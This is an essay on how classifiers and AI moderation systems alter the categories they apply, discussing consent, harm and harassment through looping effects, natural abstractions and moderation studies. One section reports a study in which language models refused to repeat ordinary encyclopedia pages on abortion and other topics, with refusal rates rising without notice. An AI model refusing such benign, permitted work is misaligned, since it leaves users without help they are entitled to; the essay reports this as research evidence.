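People give consent by doing something that others recognise as giving it. This is partly like bidding at an auction, where raising a paddle counts as a bid because the auction house has made that the rule. If it announced that a nod would also count, some people would start nodding and others would take care not to. Cooper rejected most of what Hacking took from Anscombe's idea of acting under a description, but accepted that promising and marrying depend on descriptions. Consent plausibly does too. A public criterion can therefore change both which acts count as consent and which acts people perform.

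Chayn proposes that platforms ask anyone posting a photograph to confirm that every identifiable person in it has consented. Suppose a platform introduces this prompt. Tom, who photographs all his friends' parties, asks everyone at first, but after a few months he just ticks the box. The tick is then a less reliable sign that his friends consented, although the meaning of consent hasn't changed.

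Suppose instead that his friends get used to being asked. Smiling for the camera used to be enough, but now they are annoyed if he posts a picture without a clear yes. If this happens widely and the platform's definition still accepts a smile, the definition no longer fits what its users do, and the platform may have to rewrite it. That would be an unusually direct looping effect, because the criterion would have changed the acts that make up the category.

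*Online Dating as Context to Design Sexual Consent Technology* (Zytko and Furlo, 2023) notes that some scholars define consent purely as behaviour, while others require the behaviour to reflect real willingness. A new rule can quickly change the behaviour, but it does not make an unwilling person willing. She may tick the box or say yes because someone is pressing her to.

### From "no means no" to "get consent"

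Campaigns against sexual violence have already changed the public criterion for consent once, without AI. Beres (2014) recounts in *Rethinking the concept of consent for anti-sexual violence activism and education* that the "no means no" messages of the 1990s gave way to "yes means yes" and "get consent", which shifted the focus from refusal to a positive sign of agreement. Antioch College in the United States went furthest, requiring students to ask for verbal consent to each new sexual activity, every time. In Canada, a landmark case established that consent cannot be implied and that whoever initiates sex must make sure the other person consents.

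Affirmative consent, the newer standard, has had wide support in research and public policy, but Zytko and Furlo report studies finding that few people practise it. Most still rely on indirect signs, which a partner can misread. This suggests that people do not readily adopt a new public criterion.

Beres's interviews suggest that people may also separate the word "consent" from what they do. Beres spoke to 21 young adults in a Canadian resort town in 2005 about casual sex, and to 34 people in New Zealand in 2008 about their relationships. The interviews first covered how people could tell that a partner was willing. Participants described this in detail, mentioning changes in breathing, slight hesitation and whether the other person was joining in. One man described trying something a little more intimate, waiting to see whether his partner was comfortable, and then trying again.

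Towards the end, Beres asked participants to define consent, and the answers became much cruder. Many described a bare minimum, such as the woman not saying no. Others treated it as a single moment, such as agreeing to go home with someone. Some couples said it had nothing to do with them; one woman said, "you don't knock at your own house". Yet the same couples had described noticing when one of them didn't want sex, and not having it. Another participant called a friend's experiences consensual, because the friend didn't know how to say no, but also called them rape.

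Beres concludes that young people may understand a partner's willingness quite well while regarding consent as a formal or legal matter, so a slogan such as "get consent" may not achieve its purpose. The order of the questions may have exaggerated this contrast, because participants who had just spent an hour discussing how they recognised willingness could reasonably have assumed that "consent" meant something else. They were also describing their own conduct, which people tend to present favourably.

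The study cannot show what the campaigns changed, since Beres did not interview anyone before and after them. Some of the posters and postcards Beres cites appeared only after the Canadian interviews. One woman's answer hints that the newer standard had reached people without replacing the older one. She said that people consent by not saying no, then added that she didn't know if this was "politically correct".

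The steps in this history are in the wrong order for a loop. Campaigners and lawmakers revised the criterion first, and most people's behaviour seems to have changed little. The reformers' reasons also differed from those a loop requires. Some advocates of explicit consent thought that men and women often misunderstood each other, a theory that Beres disputes, and others wanted to make the person initiating sex responsible for checking. The history would fit a loop if "no means no" had taught many men to treat silence as permission, and reformers had changed the rule for that reason. This is possible, but neither Beres nor Zytko and Furlo provide evidence of it.

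### Consent apps and dating apps

Some "consent apps" let partners record their agreement just before sex but give them no way to withdraw it. Critics object that people can change their minds during sex. If partners or a court came to treat the record as conclusive proof of consent, the app would have changed what counts as consent in a way that protects the person holding the record.

Zytko and Furlo asked 17 women and LGBTQ+ people in the United States to imagine better technology. Participants wanted tools that would help people discuss their expectations openly before they met and encourage verbal consent throughout sex. One theme in their designs was a machine that would detect discomfort a partner had not expressed. Such a device would classify consent, or at least its absence, and would have the same problem as Meta's rule. A partner might take the lack of a warning as consent. But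 the study examined what people want from future devices, so it cannot show how any device would affect them.

Zytko and Furlo cite earlier research on dating apps in which some users took emojis and profile pictures as consent to sex, and then made advances in person without checking. LGBTQ+ daters in that research tried to use the apps to discuss sex and consent more frankly, often without success. The first finding shows that people can take features designed for other purposes as signs of consent. It doesn't show that the apps made them more inclined to assume consent, since men have drawn similar conclusions from women's clothes. The daters also interpreted the signs themselves, without the apps applying any criterion of consent.

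### How to test for an effect of AI

None of these studies shows an AI system's criterion changing how people ask for, give or understand consent. In the Oversight Board's case, a criterion did not capture a woman's situation, and in the test of image editing, chatbots applied a questionable one. Neither included follow-up with users on what they learned from the criterion.

A short experiment could begin with that line. One group would use an image editor that refuses to remove dresses but removes hijabs, and another would use one that refuses both. Both groups would then judge whether it is acceptable to make various edits to a stranger's photograph without asking. If the first group became more tolerant of removing a hijab, the system's criterion would have affected their idea of when consent is necessary, at least briefly.

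To find a loop, researchers would need to follow people for much longer. They could introduce the prompt about photographs in some towns and not in others, because friends photograph one another and would spoil a comparison between individuals. In a third group of towns, the platform would publish the same rule but leave enforcement to human moderators, which would separate the effect of the AI system from that of the rule. Before the change and again a year later, the researchers would measure:

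- how often people ask before posting a picture, including on apps without the prompt;
- whether the people in the pictures say privately that they agreed, and what they did to show it;
- whether users judge the same invented cases differently, such as a friend who smiles for a picture and later objects to its publication.

If people asked for consent more often but judged the invented cases as before, that would be classificatory feedback. If their judgments changed too, they would have started to count different acts as consent, and the researchers would then have to see whether the platform rewrote its definition as a result. The study would need the comparison towns because many women already control which pictures exist of them for reasons unrelated to any platform's rules. Chayn's interviewees said they imagined how relatives and neighbours would judge a photograph before they let anyone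 take it.

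## Does looping make a learned concept misfit its target?

Nobody has yet followed people through a whole loop with a classifier in it, so anyone who expects AI systems to spoil their own categories has to rely largely on argument. The argument runs as follows:

1. A learned concept summarises how people acted and judged when its training data were made.
2. Applying the concept changes the people it classifies.
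3. The change is large, and similar across many people.
4. The change reaches what the category is about, not only the signs of it.
5. The learned concept does not change to match.

Therefore, using the concept makes it misfit its target.

The middle premises resemble the three-part test for looping, but the argument doesn't require anyone to revise the category. It concerns the time before a revision, or cases where nobody ever revises it.

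If the fourth premise is true, the target itself has changed, so even a classifier that caught every case of what people used to mean by harassment would remove the wrong posts. By contrast, when users respell a forbidden word, a classifier makes more mistakes, but its target stays the same, so engineers can train it on the new spelling.

### Natural abstractions and the word "harm"

The conclusion would trouble anyone who relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. An abstraction here is a summary that drops most of the details about something and keeps what matters for its effects on the rest of the world. A gear consists of countless atoms, but an engineer mostly needs its angle of rotation to work out what it will do to the other parts of a machine. Similarly, an astronomer can predict a planet's path by treating its star as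 a single point with a mass.

A natural abstraction is a short summary that learners converge on because of how the world is structured. "Tree" is a likely example. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most of the world can be summarised this way, that people's everyday concepts are largely such summaries, and that many different learners, including AI systems, will arrive at roughly the same ones.

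Researchers found that CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects pictures with text, has a single artificial neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". This looks much like a human concept. But many image classifiers have relied on an object's texture where people rely on its shape. Neither finding concerns a category whose members react to being classified.

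If "harm" is a natural abstraction, developers don't need a complete definition of it. A model trained on enough text will already have the concept, and a few examples should be sufficient to pick it out. Wentworth thinks the things people care about are probably natural abstractions, but is less sure about human values as a whole, because values differ so much between distant cultures.

Looping raises a different difficulty. Trees don't change when a model classifies them, but if the argument is sound, using a concept of harm changes what the concept summarises. Developers who trained models a few years apart would get different concepts, and each concept would go out of date because people had used it. The hypothesis does allow learners with different data to have different concepts. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would soon acquire one if they moved somewhere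 snowy. However, the snow was already there to be discovered, and if the argument is sound, there may be nothing comparable to discover in the case of harm.

### Whether a learned concept is a snapshot

The first premise fits a small classifier best. If twenty annotators label posts in March, the model learns what those twenty people thought of the posts at the time. A large language model learns from text that people wrote over centuries, including old laws, novels and arguments about whether parents may hit their children. Its learned concept of harm may therefore include how people have disagreed about harm and changed their minds.

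A summary of old data can also stay correct. Old tables of water's boiling point at different pressures are still accurate because water responds to pressure as it always did. The first premise describes where a concept came from, which isn't enough to show that the concept will go out of date.

The evidence for the second premise is good in some settings, such as the tags that Instagram restricted, and missing in others, such as families with hidden risk scores. Even where a label clearly changes people, it may not move them in one direction. Laimann imagines a man whom others class as a criminal. The label troubles him, so he resolves to obey the law, but it also rules him out of many jobs, which makes illegal work more tempting. The label could transform his life and still describe him about as accurately as before.

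### Whether the category has a biological anchor

Tsou calls Hacking's inference from mere feedback to looping a hasty generalisation, and the same objection applies to the step from the second premise to the third. Concluding that harm is unstable because users react to moderation would be the same mistake.

Tsou's counterexamples are biological kinds, whose members share biological properties that explain many of their other features. A diagnosis of HIV can bring stress and stigma and change how a patient lives, but it doesn't change the virus, how doctors recognise the infection or which drugs treat it. Tsou thinks the same holds, with qualifications, for some psychiatric categories such as schizophrenia, though the biological evidence there is more controversial.

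This rests on the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory that members of many kinds, such as species and diseases, share a cluster of properties rather than a single defining one. The properties keep occurring together because some mechanism holds the cluster in place. Boyd calls these homeostatic property clusters. Tsou adds that for a kind to support reliable and informative predictions, at least part of that mechanism must be inside its members, for example in their genes or physiology.

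A category can also have an anchor for only part of its content. According to Tsou, the largest cross-cultural study of depression, from 1983, found a common core of symptoms that included sadness, anxiety, lack of energy and feelings of worthlessness. But patients in China more typically complain of headaches and dizziness, and patients in Western countries of guilt. Tsou suggests that looping may produce such subtypes while the core stays the same, and that the more uniform a condition is across cultures, the more it is probably determined by biology.

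Abuse may have an anchor of this kind. Suppose a country X-rays every baby at its first birthday, and a classifier flags patterns of healed fractures that suggest abuse. All parents know about the check. Anxious parents handle their babies more carefully and indignant ones write to the newspapers, but a twisted arm still breaks and heals as it did before. The classifier has changed how many parents behave without changing how well its concept fits.

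This works because bones provide the anchor. If some parents turned to cruelty that leaves no fractures, the classifier would miss it, so the anchor applies to one kind of injury and not to abuse as a whole. Neglect and humiliation also damage children, and some of that damage may be much the same everywhere. But how much supervision a ten-year-old needs depends on the neighbourhood and on what other parents do. Harm in general varies in the same way, from poisoning, which has a firm biological anchor, to a damaged reputation, which has hardly any.

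Tsou's defence of stable kinds does not cover consent. Willingness is a state of mind and presumably has some basis in the brain, but nothing in anyone's biology determines whether a nod, a signature or silence counts as agreement. In *Social Construction, HPC Kinds, and the Projectability of Human Categories*, Tsou argues that purely social kinds support only short-lived predictions. Teachers, for example, are less likely than other people to go to prison, but this depends on social arrangements that could change. Even Tsou, a critic of Hacking, would therefore expect consent to be a fairly unstable category. Whether a classifier would cause it to change remains an open question.

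### Whether the wrong stays fixed while its forms vary

One reply to the fourth premise is that people invent new ways to do an old wrong. A husband who once opened his wife's letters may now read her phone and track her car. If a model has learned to recognise control, and not just the opening of letters, it can identify the new behaviour as abuse even though nothing like it appeared in the training data. Looping would then change the forms abuse takes, but the wrong itself would stay the same, and so would the concept's target.

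Hacking's own work partly supports this. Tsou explains that Hacking borrowed the philosopher Hilary Putnam's distinction between what a word refers to and the stereotype that goes with it. Hacking proposed that "autism" refers to some underlying pathology, which naming does not affect, while the stereotype of autistic people interacts with the people it describes. Similarly, one could say that "abuse" refers to a fixed wrong and only the picture of a typical abuser changes.

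The comparison between autism and child abuse is imperfect, because research might one day identify the pathology behind autism, but no scan will show which ways of treating a child are wrong. People have to define the wrong in words, and a definition general enough to stay true over time leaves many cases undecided. "Treating a child in a way that does serious damage" would have made sense to reformers in 1874, but it doesn't settle whether shouting at a child is abuse.

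Khalidi imagines campaigners persuading the public to recognise child prostitution as a form of child abuse, and thinks this would change people's understanding of abuse as well as add to the number of cases. Someone who thinks abuse is a fixed wrong would answer that child prostitution was always abuse and that the campaigners made others see it. But then a model trained on the earlier judgments was wrong about child prostitution from the day it went into use. The argument that looping caused the misfit would fail, but the model would still be unreliable on child prostitution.

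Classification can also affect how much an act hurts. Hacking gives the example of a woman who decides, thirty years later, that her uncle abused her. She may now suffer from the memory in a way she didn't before. The principle that one should not cause lasting distress has stayed the same, but which acts cause it depends partly on how people classify them. A model that had learned the principle perfectly would still need up-to-date knowledge of what hurts people.

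The reply is weakest for consent. Suppose a dating app lets people send intimate pictures only after a classifier detects in the chat that the recipient has agreed. In the chats it was trained on, people who answered "sure" to "can I send you something?" meant it. Now that senders have to ask, many ask everyone they talk to. Refusing begins to seem rude, so people say "sure" to be polite. A year later, users no longer take "sure" as permission, any more than they take "fine, thanks" as a report on someone's health, but the classifier still classifies it as permission.

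If consent is an act that others recognise as giving permission, the app's use of the concept changed which acts count as consenting. This is the misfit the argument predicts, and all five premises are true. If consent is real willingness, the target hasn't changed, and "sure" was only ever a sign of willingness. The women who receive unwanted pictures are equally badly off on both views, but the engineers should respond differently. On the first view, they should find out what users now count as permission, and on the second, they should find a better sign of willingness.

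### A learner that models the loop

If a company trains a model once and never updates it, the fifth premise is true by definition. But the model's concept might already allow for changes in its target. Laimann points out that dogs will probably look very different in 200 years, and that this poses no problem for biologists, who understand how breeding and selection change them. A model could similarly learn how people respond to enforcement, such as that users respell restricted words, or that people who have to say yes many times a day stop meaning it.

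Such a learner's concept of "harassment" would be less like a list of typical posts than like a rule for predicting what people will do under different policies. In the earlier example of the company that publishes how talkative it expects its users to be, the rule would be the formula 10 + 0.5θ, which stays the same even though the average changes with every announcement. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, propose something similar for kinds in general. They want to shift attention from the properties that members of a kind share to the path they follow through time. For example, a caterpillar and a butterfly look nothing alike, but they are stages of one predictable development.

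The learner would need records of how people behaved under several different rules, and few companies have them. Language models have an advantage because their training data includes a lot of writing about how people evade censorship. A model can use this to predict that users will replace a banned word, but it may still fail to predict which substitute they will choose.

It is harder to say what the word would then refer to. Suppose a platform's model correctly predicts that, after two years of lax enforcement, most users will no longer regard insults about someone's religion as harassment. "Harassment" could refer to what users count as harassment today, to what they will count in two years, or to whatever makes such insults wrong regardless of what users think. The prediction is the same on all three readings, so it can't show which is right. If the word referred to whatever users came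 to count as harassment, a platform could abolish harassment by getting users accustomed to it, which can't be right if the people insulted are still afraid to log in.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) describes a theory of reference that may help. On this theory, a word refers to whatever underlies the samples that people apply it to, so "water" already referred to H2O before anyone knew any chemistry. Speakers can therefore be badly mistaken about what they are referring to. Some philosophers extend this to words such as "race", which may refer to something that social practices produce even though most speakers think it is natural. "Harassment" could likewise turn out to refer to a pattern that moderation helps to sustain, without users realising it.

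Thomasson (2003) argues that reference to institutional kinds can't always work in this purely causal way, because people have privileged knowledge of their own institutions that protects them from certain errors. If everyone at an auction treats a nod as a bid, they can hardly all be wrong that it counts as one. Individuals can still make mistakes. Westfall, in *Mindshaping and Constructing Kinds*, describes a view on which society sets the standards for a kind, but people may be wrong about which things meet them, as when counterfeit money fools a shopkeeper.

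For consent, this means that a model of the loop could track what users currently treat as permission and detect when someone claims a permission that nobody gave. But it could not determine whether users' standards are good, for instance whether a community ought to treat silence as agreement. Allowing for the loop answers the fifth premise as far as prediction goes, but somebody still has to decide which of the things the model predicts should count as consent.

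### When people come to fit the concept

The argument has a gap even if its premises are true, because they don't establish which way people change. Suppose a company installs software that warns employees when a message sounds hostile. The model was trained on messages from a more formal workplace, where only angry people left out the greeting, so it flags any message without one. At this company, people usually leave out greetings because they are busy. Of the 1,000 messages a month that have no greeting, only 100 are meant to be unfriendly.

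Employees dislike the warnings and start to add greetings. After a year, hardly anyone leaves them out except to be cold, and colleagues who receive a message without one take it as a snub. Now 125 messages a month lack a greeting, and 100 of them are unfriendly. The share of correct flags has risen from 10% to 80%, although nobody has changed the model. All five premises are true, and leaving out the greeting has even become a way of being hostile, which it wasn't before. But the conclusion is false, because the concept fits its target better than it did at the start.

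The philosopher Ron Mallon has studied how categories harden in this way. Mallon's *The Construction of Human Kinds* treats socially constructed kinds as "real, sometimes stable products" of how people think and talk. The account starts from social roles. In the definition Westfall quotes, a social role exists when people have a term or idea that picks out a category of persons, along with beliefs and evaluations about them, and many of these are common knowledge in the community.

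A role can then become entrenched. People placed in it find some actions easier or more obvious than others, and those around them treat them according to the role. Institutions also build the category into the environment, and Tsou gives residential segregation in the United States and official definitions as Mallon's examples. The people in the role therefore come to have more and more in common. Mallon argues that they can end up as one of Boyd's property clusters, with social mechanisms keeping the shared properties together as physiology does in a disease.

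AI systems could strengthen some of these mechanisms, since they apply a category every time and to everyone. But Mallon's definition also requires common knowledge, which a published rule about greetings provides and a risk score that families never see does not. Learned concepts lie in between, because people know that a classifier exists and have theories about it, but nobody can read the concept. People will therefore probably conform to what they think the concept is, as the job applicants did, and their behavior will fit the learned concept only if their theories are roughly right.

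How often people conform to a classification is uncertain. Laimann reports that Mallon expects stabilising feedback to be more common and more powerful than destabilising feedback. If so, the argument that looping makes a concept misfit its target would usually fail. But Tsou notes that Mallon explicitly explains only how social roles could become stable kinds, and doubts that social mechanisms can hold a category in place for long. The evidence about AI systems includes both kinds of feedback. Some applicants presented themselves as the analytical people they thought an algorithm wanted, and some users respelled tags to escape an algorithm.

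Conformity also weakens a natural test of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Suppose another firm trains its own model from scratch on this company's messages. That model will probably also learn that a missing greeting is hostile. Agreement between two separately trained models would normally suggest that the concept is a natural abstraction. Here they agree because the first model changed how people in the office wrote, and the second learned from their messages. If both models did badly at a company that had never used such software, enforcement would be the likely source of the pattern.

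### Change that nobody understands

Laimann argues that the problem with human categories is change that nobody understands, not change itself. If that is right, stability that nobody understands can also cause problems.

This is clearest when a category seems to work. Destabilising feedback is easier to notice, because people stop matching their description, whereas stabilising feedback can make a false theory look successful. Laimann's example is the belief that men and women differ by nature in character and ability. Societies that held this belief brought boys and girls up differently and gave them different opportunities. The children grew up to be different, and scientists took this as evidence for the belief. But predictions based on the belief were unreliable in societies that did these things differently. The greeting software is a smaller example. Its model may well be performatively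 stable, and the company sees only that accuracy has gone up.

Laimann also denies that understanding a changing kind depends on scientists keeping up with the people they study. Some bacteria multiply so fast that, within thirty hours, every position in the genome will have mutated many times among one cell's descendants. Biologists still understand these bacteria quite well because they can run controlled experiments and draw on what they know about slower organisms. Species that change very slowly can be harder to understand in one respect, because nobody sees them evolve. For AI systems, this suggests that whether anyone knows why users change matters more than how quickly they change.

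Laimann argues that people's changes are so hard to understand because many human categories combine two kinds. A "base kind" consists of the properties that define the category, and a "status kind" is the social position people occupy because others place them in that category. The base kind "unemployed" consists of people who have no paid work and are available for it, and the status attached to it includes stigma. Researchers long attributed unemployed people's poor health to money worries and empty days, which come with having no job. A 2015 study that Laimann cites found that stigma also harmed their health, and that hardly any researchers had studied this effect.

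A classifier can easily have the same blind spot. Its training data may contain thousands of angry posts without any record of which authors had already had posts removed or accounts suspended. If being flagged makes some people angrier, the model will treat anger that is partly a result of being flagged as part of their character. The engineers could add users' moderation histories to the data, and a learner that modelled the loop would certainly need them.

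Even then, a learner would have trouble with rare events. Laimann asks why the Stonewall riots of 1969 in New York led to a movement that transformed what it meant to be classified as homosexual. Historians have several explanations but no experiment that could decide between them. A learner might become very good at predicting the next respelling, which has thousands of precedents, and still fail to predict that a group of users was about to reject the whole category. The argument for misfit is most plausible for such changes, because they are large, they concern what the category is about, and a model could not have learned to predict them from its training data.

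### Whether a category that people have shaped is less real

A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis might reply that products of enforcement, such as hostile missing greetings, were never natural abstractions, because only kinds that exist independently of what people think would count. Khalidi argues that this line is very hard to draw. Dogs, polystyrene and the element roentgenium all exist because people had an idea and acted on it, and scientists treat them as real kinds. Tsou gives cannabis as another example. After governments classified it as an illegal drug, growers bred much stronger varieties, and botanists still disagree about how many species there are.

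Khalidi considers four ways to separate these from human categories and finds none of them adequate. Nature limits chemists more strictly than it limits societies, since no one could create a lasting element with 120 protons and 10 neutrons, but this is a difference of degree. Whether people created a kind on purpose doesn't separate the two groups either, because breeders planned the grain triticale far more deliberately than anyone planned the category of child abuse. Polystyrene depended on human thought to exist at all, even though, unlike a person with a diagnosis, it won't react any further to what people think of it. Finally, dogs might have evolved without people, whereas child abusers could not have existed without them, but using that as the criterion would make every human category unreal by definition.

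Khalidi concludes that, unless someone finds a better criterion, we should call a kind real if explanations and successful predictions require it. Harm, abuse and consent would probably meet this criterion, and so would the hostile missing greeting, for as long as people at that company keep to the custom.

This answers the charge that looping makes words like "harm" unreal, but it doesn't give people who rely on the natural abstraction hypothesis what they hoped for, which is a capable model that arrives at the concept of harm people already have. If concepts shaped by enforcement can be natural abstractions, a model might converge on one that an earlier classifier helped to create, and that people would have rejected before that classifier was introduced. At the company with the greeting software, 25 messages a month still come from people who are merely in a hurry. They write as they always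 did, but now both the software and their colleagues treat them as hostile.

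## Retraining, redefining or holding a category fixed

When a classifier no longer fits the people it classifies, the organisation using it can keep the old definition, retrain the model on how people now behave and judge, or openly decide to change the definition. The choice matters a great deal, as the example of an invented company shows.

### One company, three responses

In 2024, the company defines harassment as messages that insult, threaten or humiliate a colleague. A panel of employees labels several thousand messages, engineers train a classifier on the labels, and the human resources department (HR) reviews whatever the classifier flags. By 2026, people have reacted to it in three ways:

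- Someone who wants to insult a slow colleague calls him "a legend", which the classifier doesn't flag.
- Teams shut out people they dislike, with messages such as "let's do this one without Priya". The classifier doesn't flag these either.
- Managers who fear a flag have almost stopped criticising work in writing. "This report isn't good enough" was routine in 2024 and now comes as a shock.

| Message | Old definition kept | Model retrained on current judgments | Definition openly revised |
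|---|---|---|---|
| "He's a legend" (as an insult) | Missed, unless engineers update the model | Flagged | Flagged, once engineers update the model |
| "Let's do this one without Priya" | Unclear | Allowed, because it is now common | Flagged if it keeps her from her work |
| "This report isn't good enough" | Allowed | Flagged, because it is now rare | Allowed |

If the company keeps the old definition, its figures for 2024 and 2026 count the same thing, and HR treats someone accused this year as it would have two years ago. The company can still retrain the model with added examples of "legend". But the definition doesn't settle whether leaving Priya out humiliates her, so HR has to decide case by case. Freezing the model as well would be worse, and the company might not notice the damage. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that language may change little overall while a toxicity classifier starts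 to miss more harmful posts.

Suppose instead that the company has a new panel label messages from 2026 and retrains the model on the results. The new model catches "legend" without anyone explaining it. But the panel has got used to exclusion and labels most of it as ordinary. People took up exclusion partly because the first model didn't flag it, so the second model learns not to flag conduct that the first one encouraged. The panel hardly ever sees blunt criticism, however, so it finds it harsh and labels it harassment, and managers then write even less of it. Repeated retraining could settle into this pattern, with a model that predicts the panel's labels very accurately.

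Using HR's records instead of a panel would create what Fybish and Susnjak call a model feedback loop, because HR investigates only flagged messages and its records contain no confirmed cases of exclusion.

The company can't assume that rarity will make its panel stricter. The experiment in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a small effect of the kind seen with the blue dots, and *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that rarity typically makes people more cautious. The company could check by mixing a few hundred undated messages from 2024 into the new panel's work. If the new panel labels them differently from the first panel, people's judgments have probably changed, and not only their messages. Keeping some members of the first panel would help rule out the possibility that the two groups simply judge differently.

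To revise its definition of harassment openly, the company publishes a draft and invites comments for two months. It decides that harassment includes deliberately excluding someone from work they need to do, but not criticising a piece of work. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* reports that the meaning of "bullying" had already widened to include shunning.

An open decision lets employees object before the rule applies to them and requires the company to give reasons. But Priya remains excluded during the consultation, and people can learn from the published rule how to stay just within it. The outcome could also be unjust, for instance if most employees say they like being able to exclude people.

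Retraining is a good response to "legend", because only a sign of harassment has changed. It is a poor way to decide whether the company ought to count exclusion or criticism as harassment, because the panel's labels may only record what its members have got used to.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

Revising a definition used to take weeks or months because people had to relabel the training data. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, explains that if a classifier reads the policy directly, an operator only has to edit the policy document. Willner co-founded Zentropi, which sells such a system, and so has an interest in presenting it well.

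Willner used it to build a classifier for requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs. A solid first draft took half an hour, and handling edge cases took another half hour. The classifier performed well on real requests from X, but Willner had not tested it on a second set and expected it to be less accurate there.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) report in *CoPE* that they trained the underlying model on the same posts under contradictory policies, so that a post could break one policy and comply with another. The model therefore had to rely on each policy's wording rather than on a general sense of what hate speech looks like. The method requires policies that independent readers apply in nearly the same way. Willner concedes that a rule such as "this feels creepy" may not be clear enough.

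Harassment was the model's weakest category. On the researchers' own test, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught, was 73% for harassment and 91% for hate speech. About three in ten of its harassment flags were wrong, and it missed about two in ten harassment violations. The researchers couldn't tell whether inconsistent data or the difficulty of the category caused the low score. In an office where harassment is rare, a larger share of the flags would probably be wrong.

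An independent test gives some support to models that work from a written policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave several models Bluesky's policy. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model had an F1 score of 0.60, while Bluesky's own system had 0.22. Only 27 of these posts were harmful, so a handful of decisions could change the scores noticeably. When given detailed rules, models flagged roughly half as many posts and came closer to human judgments. But Llama Guard scored only 0.14, and even with the full policy it did worse than the general model it was built from. A company therefore has to test whether its model follows a new policy.

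Past decisions can take the place of rules. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models earlier moderation decisions to generalise from, the best score was almost the same as with rules (0.59), but the most advanced models cost about three times as much to run. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system that adapts to new policies only through changes to its library of past cases. The invented company could add HR's ruling on Priya to such a library. Someone would still need to check the rulings, or the library could come to reflect the same habits as the panel.

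A written policy also has gaps. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes another policy-reading system, acknowledges that the system may label a risk as safe if the policy doesn't cover it. If a company had never thought about exclusion when writing its policy, the system might label that risk as safe.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that editing a prompt is a poor substitute for governing a community, because communities may reword their rules to suit the AI, and members who no longer apply the rules lose the expertise they need to revise them. The model's developer can also give its own instructions priority over the community's. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the invented case, since HR staff who no longer read ordinary messages would be slow to notice what "legend" had come to mean.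 A company that can change its definition in a minute can also do so just before it decides an awkward complaint, unless it has to publish each version with its date.

### Changes that nobody announces

A category can also shift when a new version of a model interprets the same policy differently. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested whether outsiders could detect unannounced changes. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, mostly drawn from the Pew Research Center's research topics. Every two weeks, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page, and counted the refusals. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation classifier. Encyclopedia articles should seldom break a rule, and overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

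Refusals on some topics rose without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from zero to 20% in early September, although this involved only two pages.

To allow for random variation, the researchers ran some pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time, "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times and "Skilled worker" never. It had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular tests, which shows that a single run can mislead. The researchers still concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased, but they could not establish why. Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication at the time, but this could be a coincidence. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, even though it repeated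 many longer pages.

This is good evidence that what a model treats as too sensitive can change within weeks without public notice. It isn't evidence of looping, because the study didn't examine whether users had changed or how they responded. The invented company could also use this method, by running its labelled messages from 2024 through each new version of a model before adopting it.

### Letting each person draw the line

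Some researchers would at least partly give up the single shared definition. For *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built a browser extension that lets people describe what they want to avoid, then blurs, rewrites or redraws that part of a post. One person recovering from binge eating wanted to see pictures of his friends but not of their food.

The researchers interviewed 12 people about distressing content and then watched 15 people use the extension on Reddit for about an hour each. Participants said they felt more in control. Twelve of them later compared pairs of altered posts, and preferred the system's first choice to a close alternative about 63% of the time for images and 79% for text. The studies were small and short, and some participants saw no posts that matched their filters.

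People's preferences also change as they use a filter. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, tested a tool that groups a filter's mistakes and lets the user decide which to correct. All 16 participants in an experiment preferred revising filters this way to a fully automatic method. Ten YouTube creators then used the tool for three weeks to sort their comments, and all built a range of filters.

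Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, measured how much a personal boundary improves predictions. They built profiles of 100 people who had rated comments for hate speech, and tested how well a filter predicted each person's judgments. A filter based on the average profile had an F1 score of 61.8%, and one that used personal profiles had a score of 81.5%. But BERTweet, a model with no personal information, had scored 80.5% on the same dataset in an earlier study. The two studies may not have tested against the same labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a better classifier could achieve without personal profiles.

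Their system can also create a small-scale version of the problem with retraining. If a user doesn't flag a comment that is well above their threshold, the system raises the threshold. This makes sense if the user didn't mind the comment, but a user who is too tired to keep flagging insults would gradually see more of them.

Gajewska and colleagues warn that personal filters could shift the work of staying safe onto victims. They want platforms to enforce a minimum standard against severe abuse, and suggest that users could adopt profiles made by civil society groups instead of building their own. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh likewise leave clearly illegal content outside their scheme. Another reason for common rules is that a filter changes only what its owner sees. That is enough for food pictures, where the harm comes from seeing them. But if Priya hides the rumours about her, her colleagues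 can still read them, and a woman whose former boyfriend posts her photograph needs it hidden from other people.

### Who may revise a category

In January 2026, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 to withdraw its 2024 guidance to employers on unlawful harassment. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the commission skipped the usual public comment period of at least 30 days. Boyle (2026) explains in *Federal* that the vote followed a presidential directive and a federal court ruling that struck down key sections of the guidance because the commission had exceeded its authority on sexual orientation and gender identity. The EEOC (2026) stressed that the laws against harassment remained in place.

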